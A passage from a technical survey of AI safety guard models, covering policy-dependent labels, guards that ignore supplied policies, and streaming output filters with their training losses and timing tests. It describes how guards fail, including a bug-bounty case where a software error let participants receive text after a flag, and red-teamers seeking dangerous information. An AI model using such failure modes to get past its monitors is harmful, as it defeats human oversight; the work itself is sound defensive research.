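The two columns show the same model and differ only in how they treat the middle label. Loose mode scores 8.7 points higher on ToxicChat and 10.4 points lower on Aegis, but the averages are almost equal. The loose models also outscore Kavumba and colleagues' own guard on ToxicChat, which the researchers attribute to a likely policy mismatch.

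A guard model's F1 score can depend on whether a benchmark counts borderline prompts as harmful, even when the model makes no errors. Suppose a test has 20 clearly harmful prompts, 20 borderline ones and 60 harmless ones, and a guard sorts all 100 correctly into its three labels. Loose mode flags only the harmful prompts, while strict mode also flags the borderline ones. If a permissive benchmark counts the borderline prompts as safe, loose mode has an F1 of 100. Strict mode flags 40 prompts, of which only 20 count as harmful, so its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 67. If a stricter benchmark counts the borderline prompts as harmful, strict mode scores 100, while loose mode misses half the harmful prompts and scores 67.

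Benchmarks may differ because their designers had different uses in mind. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* finds that labels are more inconsistent for prompts than for responses. It suggests that this is because some designers let a borderline prompt through, expecting the main model to answer it safely, while others prefer to block it.

The third label preserves information that a two-label guard discards. When the Qwen Team trained a 4-billion-parameter guard without it, the guard scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. With the label, it scored 80.9 on ToxicChat in loose mode and 90.9 on Aegis in strict mode. The difference was small on most of the other benchmarks. The gains depend on choosing the right mode, and the team's main reported averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. A deployer can choose a mode by labelling a sample of its own traffic under its own rules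 and comparing the modes on it.

Two modes can't express every policy. The procedure finds texts near the boundary of the Qwen Team's own labels, which are not necessarily the texts that deployers disagree about. If both models label explicit sexual content unsafe, it stays "unsafe", even for an adult site that permits it. Qwen3Guard also outputs a category of harm, so an operator could be strict about weapons and loose about politics, but could not use the modes to allow nudity only in medical teaching.

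### Supplying the policy as text

A more general fix is to write the rules down and include them in the guard model's input with every item. The model is then trained to predict whether a text breaks the supplied rules rather than whether it is harmful. When the rules change, the deployer only has to edit a document, whereas Anthropic had to retrain its biology classifier.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works this way. It is a pair of open-weight models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that classify content under a supplied policy (*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, 2026). OpenAI further trained its gpt-oss reasoning model by reinforcement learning on an internal policy-labelling task (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, 2026). To test the smaller model, *CourtGuard*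 (2026) put the policy in the developer message and the prompt and response to be judged in the user message.

Several newer guards have a default policy that operators can change. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) starts with 28 categories, which operators can extend, narrow or supplement when they run the guard. The default policy in *SingGuard* (2026) covers more than 80 kinds of risk, and operators can use a subset of it, revise it or supply entirely new rules. Its developers also trained it on counterfactual labels, the labels that would be correct under a different policy.

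*AdaGuard* (2026) treats a policy as a numbered list of rules whose numbers have no meaning outside that list. The guard writes an analysis, then names the rules the text violates. Its 4-billion-parameter version was right 89.3% of the time on one benchmark of user-written policies and 71.8% on another, so accuracy on one set of rules may not carry over to another. Such guards are also hard to compare because, as *SafePyramid* (2026) notes, developers have not agreed on what handling a policy involves or what a guard should output.

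### Written rules or worked examples

A deployer could also convey its policy through examples of past decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared the two methods on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They used 1,000 random posts, 1,000 that Bluesky had labelled for moderation, 1,000 unlabelled posts that resembled the labelled ones, and 1,000 from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

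For the instruction-driven method, the models received Bluesky's label definitions, either alone or with the reasons behind the policy, detailed enforcement rules, or both. The full text was about 3,000 words. Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' rules, so the researchers used rules from Hive, the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels. For the example-driven method, the models received ten moderated posts for each label and ten safe posts. The researchers tried choosing moderated posts at random, those most typical of each label, and those most similar to the post under review, and found that the typical ones worked best.

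| F1 on random posts | Full written policy | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Detailed rules helped mainly by cutting the share of posts the models flagged roughly in half. Examples made Gemma 4 flag more posts, which raised the share of harmful posts it caught from 67% to 92% but lowered its precision from 42% to 31%.

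The difference for Gemini 3.5 is too small to support a conclusion. Only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) were harmful, so a single post changes recall by almost four percentage points. The examples may also have been less effective because they reflected a slightly different policy from the one used in the test. They came from Bluesky's moderation system, and the researchers judged only 83.7% of the posts in their sample of its decisions to be unsafe.

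Speed and cost are clearer reasons to prefer written rules. Gemma 4 ran more than six times slower with typical examples than with written rules, because each query included many extra posts and images. Using examples also made labelling the benchmark cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6. A deployer that changed its policy would presumably also have to review its old examples, since some would now have the wrong label.

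### Whether guards follow a changed policy

A guard model can apply the policy it learned in training even when its prompt contains a different one. Ordinary accuracy tests rarely reveal this because most safety policies are similar. Alloula and colleagues found that models used as safety judges were about as accurate with no policy in the prompt as with a standard one.

To separate the two possibilities, the researchers needed policies that differed from the standard one. They tested 13 models, including Llama Guard 4, Nvidia's Nemotron guard and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. One dataset contained 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Annotators had recorded each prompt's topic and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under any policy based on those two facts. One altered policy made everything about self-harm safe and everything about sex unsafe.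 Another made any mention of a listed topic unsafe, even neutral information. More than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but on average only about 5% did.

Most of the models could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with what they had learned. Under a policy that made only ball sports unsafe, most judged texts about sports and other harmless topics with over 95% accuracy, though Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did significantly worse. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" in the altered safety policies more than doubled the number of changed verdicts, which suggests that the original words lead the models to apply the policy they already learned.

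Renaming the labels is not a reliable fix, though, because the changed verdicts can be wrong. Average accuracy, with safe and unsafe items weighted equally, rose from 57.5% to 68.1% for prompts under the first altered policy, but fell from 68.4% to 49.4% for responses under the stricter policy, which is about what guessing would achieve. These averages combine general models with specialised guards, so they are weak evidence about gpt-oss-safeguard.

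In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that violated a policy and deleted only the violated rules, which made "safe" the correct verdict. The general model Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained specifically on user-written policies, switched in only 36%. Merely reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. With the whole policy removed, all three models tested mostly answered "safe". The models therefore responded to whether a policy was present, but often failed to connect the verdict to the relevant rule.

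Majumdar and colleagues found a similar problem on randomly sampled Bluesky posts. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general model Meta built it from, scored 0.44. Safety training may not explain the whole gap, because Meta also removed part of Scout to make the guard. Shieldstral, a guard trained on many policies and designed to accept different ones, also performed poorly. It caught 96% of harmful posts but flagged 34% of all posts, and its F1 was 0.13.

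Some evidence is more favourable. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that four judges of agent behaviour responded strongly, and in the right direction, when a strict policy became lenient. But they also changed some verdicts when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning. A judge can follow a switch from strict to lenient by flagging less behaviour overall, without applying the individual rules. This can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Alloula and colleagues also tested an altered policy that was stricter overall.

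### When the labels are perfectly consistent

Benchmarks such as ToxicChat and Aegis surely conflict in part because their annotators read borderline prompts differently. In the Bluesky study, Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen3.5, sometimes gave different labels under the same written policy. When two researchers judged which decision was better in those cases, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the original labels was much higher, at 0.81, so most posts were not so ambiguous.

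Now suppose that annotators never make mistakes and never disagree about what a policy means. Two deployers, A and B, receive the same mix of content, but their policies give opposite verdicts on a share d of it. A filter that predicts A's labels perfectly is wrong for B on exactly that share. If A's users send a share w of the combined traffic, any filter that doesn't know whose rules apply has an average error rate of at least

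min(w, 1 − w) × d

because on each disputed item it must be wrong for one of them. With equal traffic and a disagreement of 20%, the error rate is at least 10%, however much training data the filter has.

When a filter is trained on labels from two deployers with different rules, their disagreements look like noise. If half the labels for a disputed item are "harmful", the score that minimises cross-entropy is 0.5, just as it would be if annotators had chosen labels at random. But extra annotators cannot resolve the disagreement, because each label is correct under its deployer's rules. If the filter also receives the deployer's policy as input, the best score is 1 under the policy that treats the item as harmful and 0 under the other.

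*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an image benchmark that comes close to this ideal. Three AI models first recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting. All three agreed on 97.5% of the entries. A fixed rule for each policy then turned the facts into a verdict. Since the recorded facts stay the same, only a change of policy can change the correct verdict on an image.

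The benchmark has 2,000 questions about 265 images under 28 policies. Its policy shift score uses pairs of questions in which one policy allows an image and another blocks it. A guard gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. A guard that ignores the policy scores 0, while random guessing scores about 25.

| Model | F1 (×100) | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
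| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

A guard that flagged every image would have an F1 of about 67, because about half the correct answers are "unsafe", so GuardReasoner's F1 is less impressive than it looks. The benchmark's labels do contain some errors, and human testers matched them only 88% to 90% of the time, but errors on that scale can't explain a policy shift score of 1.6.

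Song and colleagues trained their own guard, PolicyShiftGuard, on matched pairs of this kind. Let s_block be its score for "unsafe" when the policy forbids an image, and s_pass its score when another policy allows the same image. With m as a chosen margin, they added this term to the loss:

L_pair = max(0, m − (s_block − s_pass))

A guard that ignores the policy gives both questions the same score and gets the full penalty m. The penalty is zero only when the forbidding policy raises the score by at least m. Without this penalty, the larger version's F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. Li and colleagues address the same weakness by varying the list of rules throughout training and making their guard name the rules a text violates.

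Unfamiliar policies are still harder for PolicyShiftGuard. Its F1 was 86.8 on the kinds of policy it had trained on and 67.0 on policies kept out of training, where Gemini 3 Flash reached 74.2. On those unfamiliar policies, PolicyShiftGuard still handled more of the matched pairs correctly, with a policy shift score of 70.4 against Gemini's 55.9. A deployer with unusual rules should therefore test a guard on items that would be labelled differently under the usual rules, because a guard that ignores the policy can still be right about the rest.

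## Streaming filters: labels for whole responses, decisions on partial text

A filter can apply the right policy and still act at the wrong time. Chat services show a response while the model is still writing it, so an output filter has to decide whether to stop the response based on a prefix, the part written so far. Most training data have only an outcome label, which describes the finished response. The filter also can't undo its decisions. Users have already read the text it let through, and once it stops a response, nobody learns how that response would have ended.

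A service could hold back every response until a filter has read all of it, but users would then have to wait. Streaming avoids the wait but introduces two new kinds of mistake. The filter may stop a response that would have stayed harmless, or it may stop a harmful one after the user has seen the harmful part. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on Astroware's output guard, describes both mistakes and gives the example of a reply that begins by explaining what someone would first need to synthesise a compound. The reply could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

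### Running an ordinary filter on unfinished text

The simplest streaming filter is an ordinary filter run repeatedly as the text grows. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured how much this reduces detection performance. They trained four detectors on complete responses, then ran each one on every prefix of the test responses. A response counted as harmful once the detector had flagged a set number of its prefixes. The researchers chose this number, between one and ten, for each detector using held-out data. The scores are the average of F1 for harmful and harmless responses, multiplied by 100.

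| Detector | Judging complete responses | Judging prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (0.4 billion parameters) | 96.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 78.6 |

The largest detector lost the most, and nearly all of its new errors were false alarms. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it read them whole and 36.8% when it read them piece by piece. Its recall rose from 92.3% to 98.4%.

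Part of the reason is that a filter that judges a response after every token has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm, instead of one. If it wrongly flagged one harmless prefix in 1,000, independently at each token, it would stop 39% of harmless 500-token responses (1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39). Errors on neighbouring prefixes tend to coincide, so the real figure should be lower, but it can still be high. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the guard model WildGuard on responses that included the generating model's reasoning. WildGuard had an F1 of 95.4 on the complete texts, but when it checked them sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point.

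### Copying the final label to every token

A filter trained on prefixes should do better, but prefixes need labels. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used the label of the finished response for all of them. Their output filter, which guarded Anthropic's Claude models, predicted after every token whether the full response would be harmful. With y as the final label, p_t as the score after token t, and T as the number of tokens, the loss was

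L = λ × L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

BCE is the binary cross-entropy that most guards minimise. L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss for language models, which serves as a regulariser with weight λ. Every token of a harmful response gets the label "harmful", including those in a harmless introduction.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up paper, explain the consequence with two responses that open with the same harmless words. Response A then turns harmful, so y = 1. Response B stays harmless, so y = 0. During the shared opening the filter has identical text in front of it and must give both responses the same score p. The combined loss on each of those tokens is

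−log p − log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 1.39. A score of 0.01 would describe the opening far better, but its loss is 4.62. Training therefore pushes the score to 0.5 throughout a passage that contains nothing wrong.

A score of 0.5 is the correct forecast of how the response will end, since half the responses that begin this way end badly, but it is a poor guide to when to stop. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the usual formula for weighing the two errors gives a threshold of 0.01, and the filter would cut off both responses before either contained anything harmful. An operator can set the threshold above 0.5 instead, but a small classifier would still use some of its capacity to learn how often each harmless opening leads to harm, which isn't needed to recognise the harm when it appears.

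### Losses for a stop that cannot be undone

Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this by applying the loss to the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far, instead of each token's own score. They did this because, in use, one high score ends the response, and low scores afterwards make no difference. If a filter gives three tokens scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the cumulative maximum is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. If the response is harmless, the loss then penalises the mistaken 0.6 at every later token as well.

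The change lowers the best score for the shared opening. Suppose the opening has n tokens and Response B continues for another K harmless ones. The filter scores the opening at m and recognises the harm in Response A as soon as it appears. Response A contributes a loss of −n log m, all of it from the opening. Response B contributes −(n + K) log(1 − m), because its cumulative maximum can never fall below m again. The total is lowest at

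m = n / (2n + K)

If the opening has 20 tokens and the harmless continuation has 180, m is 20/220, or about 0.09, compared with 0.5 under the plain loss. The score on the opening is lower when a false alarm would cut off more harmless text.

The cumulative maximum has a practical drawback. Only the highest-scoring token so far sends a training signal back to the model, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore began with the plain scores and moved gradually to the maximum:

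score used in the loss = (1 − ω) × p_t + ω × max(p_1, …, p_t)

The weight ω rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced this with a different loss when they trained a probe on the guarded model's own activations. Let z_t be the probe's raw score at token t, before its conversion to a probability. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and higher scores mean harm is more likely. They first averaged the raw scores over the last M tokens:

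z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

With M = 16, one token at +5 among fifteen at −5 gives an average of about −4.4, so an isolated spike almost disappears. They then weighted each position's loss by how harmful the probe considered it:

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

L = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

Here σ converts the average into a probability, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. The researchers set τ to 1.

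If a harmful response has an averaged score of −5 at its first 100 positions and +5 at the next 100, each opening position has a loss of about 5, because it is labeled harmful despite its low score. With equal weights, the average loss for the response would be about 2.5, nearly all from the opening. With the new weights, the opening gets less than 0.005% of the total weight, and the loss falls to about 0.007. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no effect on the loss. By contrast, the new weights increase the loss from a false alarm. If one position out of 200 in a harmless response has an averaged score of +5 and the rest have −5, that position gets 99% of the weight, and the loss is nearly 5 instead of 0.03.

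To test the parts of this design, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people hired or rewarded for breaking safeguards, had tried to obtain dangerous information. They set every probe's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot use. The probe with neither smoothing nor weighting let the most harmful responses through. Either device improved it, and the two together did best, ahead of both the cumulative maximum and the gradual version. Windows of around 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. With the full design, about 1.4% of attempts still succeeded. (In production, this kind of probe passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier.)

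Neither the loss nor the test depends much on when the probe reacts. If the hundred high scores in the example came first instead of last, the loss would be the same. The test counted an attempt as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even at the final token. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate how many attempts succeeded. The ablation is good evidence that their loss helps a probe catch harmful responses, but it doesn't measure how much of each response a user would have read.

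### Labelling the place where harm begins

Other developers have tried to label parts of a response. Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses, to train their Streaming Content Monitor. A language model first labelled each sentence. The researchers then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and left words such as prepositions unmarked. They had also tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, and comparing the word probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of an uncensored one, but neither method produced sensible labels.

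Their rule reduces the original problem to the length of a sentence but does not remove it. The language model had the whole sentence when it assigned the label, whereas the monitor has to score the first verb before the rest has been generated. Whether "Heat" in "Heat the mixture" is labelled harmful depends partly on the words that come after it.

The monitor's loss has three parts:

L = α × L_tok + (1 − α) × L_hol + β × L_logic

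L_tok compares the token scores with the token labels. L_hol trains a second output to judge the whole response from its last token. L_logic encourages the two to agree. If h is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful and m is the highest token score,

L_logic = −log(1 − h + h × m)

When h is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, this term is 1.27. If one token scores 0.95, the term falls to 0.05. When h is 0, the term is zero regardless of the token scores, so only the token labels can discourage false alarms. The researchers remove the whole-response output after training. Leaving out L_logic lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor's score from 97.9 to 92.5, but the largest version lost only 1.3 points.

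In use, the monitor stops a response once it has counted k harmful tokens, consecutive or not. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. The largest monitor scored 97.5, compared with 78.6 for the detector of the same size trained only on complete responses. It needed on average the first 18% of a response, but that figure doesn't measure how much harmful content, if any, had already appeared.

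To train Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen Team looked for a single boundary in each harmful response. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how several language models write continuations, or rollouts, from every prefix of the response, and the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete texts judges each result. A prefix passes this test if the guard judges at least 85% of its rollouts unsafe or controversial. This cut-off agreed well with human labels in pilot experiments.

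Rollouts alone can place the boundary too early, because a language model may go on to write something harmful even when the prefix is innocent. The team therefore gave each prefix that passed to a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, with instructions to judge only the words present and not to predict what comes next. The rule is

boundary = first token i where (unsafe share of rollouts ≥ 85%) and (judge finds the prefix unsafe)

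Tokens before the boundary count as safe. The boundary token and everything after it take the label of the whole response. These labels mark the opening shared by Response A and Response B as safe in both, so a score of 0 minimizes the loss there. The trained filter flags a response after two unsafe tokens in a row, which reduces false alarms from single tokens. Its F1 is on average about two points lower than that of the version that reads complete texts.

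### Forecasting future harm

StreamGuard, the guard that Kavumba and colleagues developed, gives each prefix a label between 0 and 1. With x as the prompt, the target is the harm to expect if the response continues from here:

V(x, prefix) = expected value of O(x, prefix + continuation)

O is a judge's score for the completed response. Nobody can list all possible continuations, so the researchers sampled M of them and averaged the scores:

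v = (1/M) × Σ O(x, prefix + continuation_m)

Each prefix got sixteen rollouts, four each from two sizes of Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5, with Qwen3Guard-8B as the judge. If thirteen of the sixteen are harmful, the prefix gets a label of 0.81. Only the last token of a response keeps the original yes-or-no label.

In 2025, Anthropic copied each training response's final label back to its earlier words. With these labels, cross-entropy is lowest when the filter's score for a partial response equals the share of training responses with the same beginning that are labelled harmful. If 1,000 training responses start with "The" and 300 of them end up harmful, the best score after "The" is 0.3. Kavumba and colleagues argue against copying the label because it marks words such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe response. This is true of any single training example, but it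 is misleading about what a filter learns from many of them.

That score is also an expected future harm. StreamGuard's formula gives the copied label when M = 1, if the only rollout is the response in the dataset and the judge's verdict is that response's label. Averaged over the dataset, the two methods estimate the same kind of quantity, but they differ in how noisy each label is and where the continuations come from.

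For a prefix with a true value of 0.3, averaging over sixteen rollouts reduces the label's standard deviation from 0.46, for a single copied label, to about 0.11. The reduction matters more as a response gets longer. Thousands of responses may begin with "The", but a 50-token prefix probably occurs only once, so a filter trained on copied labels can average only over prefixes it treats as similar.

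The classifier's forecast depends on where the continuations come from. With copied labels, they come from the training mix. If the developers in the example add another 300 harmful responses that start with "The", the best score after that word rises from 0.3 to 600/1,300, or 0.46, even though the word itself is no more harmful. In traffic where one such response in 1,000 turns harmful, the right forecast would be 0.001. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.5 also assumes that the two endings are equally common in training. Elkan's base-rate formula can correct for this if training and traffic differ only in their proportions of harmful and harmless responses.

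Rollouts have this dependence too, but on which models write them rather than on which responses are collected. When Kavumba and colleagues took every rollout from Llama 3 8B, StreamGuard intervened on time in 93.8% of harmful test responses, compared with 85.9% when every rollout came from Qwen2.5 7B. The correct value of V depends on the model that will write the rest of the response, so an operator whose own model usually recovers from a risky opening would want lower forecasts than either version gives.

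All the unsafe responses in StreamGuard's training data answered unsafe prompts, so the researchers generated rollouts only for unsafe prompts. The guard therefore had no training examples of an innocent question that leads to a dangerous answer, a case that an input filter cannot catch.

### Already harmful or likely to become so

A boundary detector and a forecaster can correctly give opposite verdicts on the same prefix. Suppose a partial response contains a promise to explain how to build a bomb, but no instructions yet. A boundary detector can label it safe, but a forecaster should give it a high score because most continuations will include the instructions. The Qwen Team told its judge not to forecast, while Kavumba and colleagues trained their guard to forecast. Anthropic's 2025 filter explicitly forecast the final label, but its 2026 loss lets a probe treat an opening as harmless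 even when harmful text follows.

The operator of a streaming filter needs to know the chance that harm will appear before the next check. A forecast for the entire response is too broad, because a streaming filter can wait. The formula for ordinary filters leaves out that option and compares only flagging an item with letting it go. Suppose 30% of responses with a certain opening turn harmful, but never within the next sentence. Stopping now prevents no more harm than stopping one sentence later, and it interrupts the 70% that would have stayed harmless.

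If the service checks each piece of text before showing it, a perfect boundary detector would withhold the first harmful piece and never interrupt a harmless response. That is everything the operator wants, provided that the text before the boundary is harmless on its own. A perfect forecaster would give the shared opening a score of 0.5. With a low threshold, it would stop both responses. With a high one, it would wait until the harm was nearly certain, much as a boundary detector does.

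Forecasting is easier to justify with real detectors, because they are imperfect. A filter may miss the exact sentence where harm begins but detect the text leading up to it. Some services show text before the check is complete, so a warning a few words early is valuable. Some harm also has no clear starting point. For example, the first six steps of a ten-step procedure may be useful to someone even if a policy treats only the seventh as a violation.

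Intervening earlier can also block more harmless responses. *FreoStream* (2026), a paper on another streaming guard, attributes the blocking of sensitive but benign text to the fact that streaming guards can't read the tokens still to come. In one of StreamGuard's ablations, each prefix was labelled with the highest score among its rollouts instead of the average, so the label reflected whether harm was possible rather than how likely it was. On-time interventions rose from 92.6% to 95.1%, but false alarms on a set of harmless responses to risky-sounding prompts rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. With the lowest score, on-time interventions fell to 82.5% and false alarms to 4.1%.

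### What the timing tests measure

The main comparison between forecasting and boundary detection uses 813 unsafe responses that the Qwen Team collected. Annotators marked the sentence where each response first became unsafe or controversial. The team labelled sentences because people often disagree about the exact token, and it dropped samples on which annotators were inconsistent. Kavumba and colleagues counted an intervention as on time if it came before the end of the marked sentence. The last column gives false alarms on the harmless responses to risky-sounding prompts.

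| Filter | On time | Late | Never | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard-8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard's lead of 2.7 percentage points amounts to about 22 responses and comes entirely from catching responses that Qwen3Guard-Stream missed. Among the responses each filter flagged, StreamGuard was on time in 97.4% and Qwen3Guard-Stream in 97.6%. So StreamGuard detected more harmful responses, but the test doesn't show that forecasting made it react sooner.

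The test could hardly have shown this, because the marked sentence came first in 91% of the responses. Only about 73 responses had a complete harmless sentence before the harm. When a response is harmful almost from the start, a copied label, a boundary label and a forecast are nearly the same at every token.

The definition of "on time" also sets no limit on how early a flag can come. A filter that flagged everything at the first token would score 100%, since all 813 responses are unsafe. The low false alarm rates rule this out, but a filter could still be stopping harmful responses well before the harm. The Qwen Team's original measure is stricter on this point, counting a hit only when the first flag falls inside the marked sentence, which happened in nearly 86% of cases. The team also tested 569 samples that included the model's reasoning before its answer, where harm is harder to locate.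 In those samples, the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked directly for premature stops in *NExT-Guard*. They chose 300 responses in which the unsafe words were easy to locate and had people mark them. Both Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to fire before the first marked word. The researchers attribute this to the token labels used in training, which they consider expensive, subjective and likely to teach a filter to react to isolated keywords.

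Their alternative needs only labels for complete texts. They take a guard that has learned to judge whole responses and break its internal activations into many separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activations using only a few features at a time. For each feature j they compute

s_j = (mean on unsafe texts − mean on safe texts) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

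using the feature's highest value in each text. They keep about 32 features with the highest s_j. During streaming, the risk score at a token is the sum of those features' current values, each multiplied by its s_j. The resulting interventions came close to the human-marked positions. On three response benchmarks the method had an average F1 of 84.3, against 77.0 for the best streaming rival. But that lead depends on one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the rival 63.7. Averaged over the other two, the rival was slightly ahead.

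Yu and colleagues report the opposite problem with Qwen3Guard-Stream. On harmful responses from the WildGuardTest benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version raised its first alarm at sentence 13 on average, while their own guard, SentGuard, averaged between sentences 2 and 3. Both findings may be correct, because they come from different responses, and a filter can react too early to some and too late to others. The measures also differ, since Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the response, so a filter scores better by firing in the first sentence even if the harm starts in the tenth.

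### When the prompt gives the answer away

A filter that flags a response before any harmful text appears may have judged the prompt rather than forecast the harm. Lenin and colleagues found that 97.8% of the 144,721 unsafe responses in their first training set were harmful from the first token. A filter can achieve a low loss on such data by judging the prompt and ignoring the response.

To test for this, they paired a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt and counted the pair as correct only if the guard classified both correctly. It did so for 13.9% of the pairs. Random guessing would get about 25%, so the guard was evidently giving both responses the same label most of the time.

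FineHarm has a similar imbalance. Only 160 of its 12,837 harmful responses answer harmless prompts. A filter that labeled all responses to harmful prompts harmful and all others harmless would be correct about 79% of the time without using the text of the responses.

Lenin and colleagues responded by training the guard again on 106,043 responses aimed at its mistakes. About half of the new unsafe responses begin harmlessly. The researchers built the turning point into these responses when they generated them, so they didn't have to estimate it afterwards from rollouts. They labeled tokens before that point safe and the rest unsafe, and gave extra weight to tokens near the change. They then averaged the weights of the original and retrained models to produce the final guard. Average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%.

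A filter that waits for a long run of high-scoring tokens can do well on benchmarks full of long responses, but it can never stop a harmful answer of two or three words. The new guard's stopping rule therefore requires only one token that scores at least 0.975, or two consecutive tokens that each score at least 0.70.

### Checking text before release

Even a well-timed flag comes too late if the user has already seen the text that caused it. Sharma and colleagues found this problem in a bug-bounty programme that paid invited participants to get past their classifiers. One participant appeared to have defeated the whole system, but an error in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged a response. The classifier had worked, so better training would not have fixed the problem.

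SentGuard holds the main model's output in a hidden buffer, splits it into sentences, and shows the user only the sentences that pass a check. The guard checks the text up to the end of each sentence while the model writes the next one. The user has to wait for the first sentence, but the model doesn't stop writing for each check. A buffer also makes it safer to use a rule that requires two unsafe tokens in a row, because without a buffer the user may already have seen the first token.

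With the buffer, the guard can be trained on the same units it will classify. Yu and colleagues built a dataset of 62,000 full and partial conversations that end at sentence boundaries, each labeled according to the text so far. They sampled most heavily around the first sentence with evidence of harm. On average across five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and 7.41% of safe responses at any point. On SafeRLHF, however, it flagged 15.2% of safe responses.

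*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) isolates the release step by using fixed text patterns instead of a trained classifier. Each rule contains two patterns, and a response breaks the rule once both have appeared. The program adds each new chunk to the text it has already read and checks the rules before passing the chunk on. If the chunk completes a violation, the user never receives it.

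This is difficult because a pattern can match the text so far and then stop matching when more text arrives. Suppose a rule forbids using both "color" and "shape" as separate words in the same response. If a chunk ends in "color", the first pattern matches, but if the next chunk begins with "s", the word becomes "colors" and the pattern no longer matches. A program that permanently recorded the first match would later block "shape" by mistake. Frost's program distinguishes provisional matches from settled ones, but it doesn't wait for a match to settle when that match would complete a violation. If "color" has already appeared as a separate word and a chunk ends in "shape", the program withholds that chunk, even though the next letter might have made the word "shapes".

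Frost proved that, for patterns in a restricted format, his method makes the same decision as rescanning the entire text at every chunk, however the text is divided. Versions in two programming languages made the same decision as rescanning in all 101,653 test cases. The method took 30 milliseconds to process a text of about 16,000 characters in chunks of 64 characters, while rescanning took 97 milliseconds. Rescanning was faster with chunks of 512 characters.

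The guarantee covers only the written patterns. Frost, whose company sells the product that uses the method, states that the guarantee is not evidence of semantic safety, and a paraphrase can pass through. The rule checks whether both patterns have appeared in the text so far, so unlike a forecast or a learned boundary, it has nothing to predict and no final label to copy back to earlier text. The filter withholds the chunk that completes the match, but the user keeps the earlier chunks. That is harmless when the danger lies in the last chunk, but a user who has seen nine of a procedure's ten steps may already know enough to carry it out.

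## Agent guards: labels for finished runs, decisions before each action

A guard that checks an agent's actions has much the same timing problem as a streaming filter. The record of a finished run contains the harmful action and what happened afterwards. When the guard has to decide, the action has only been proposed and has no result yet.

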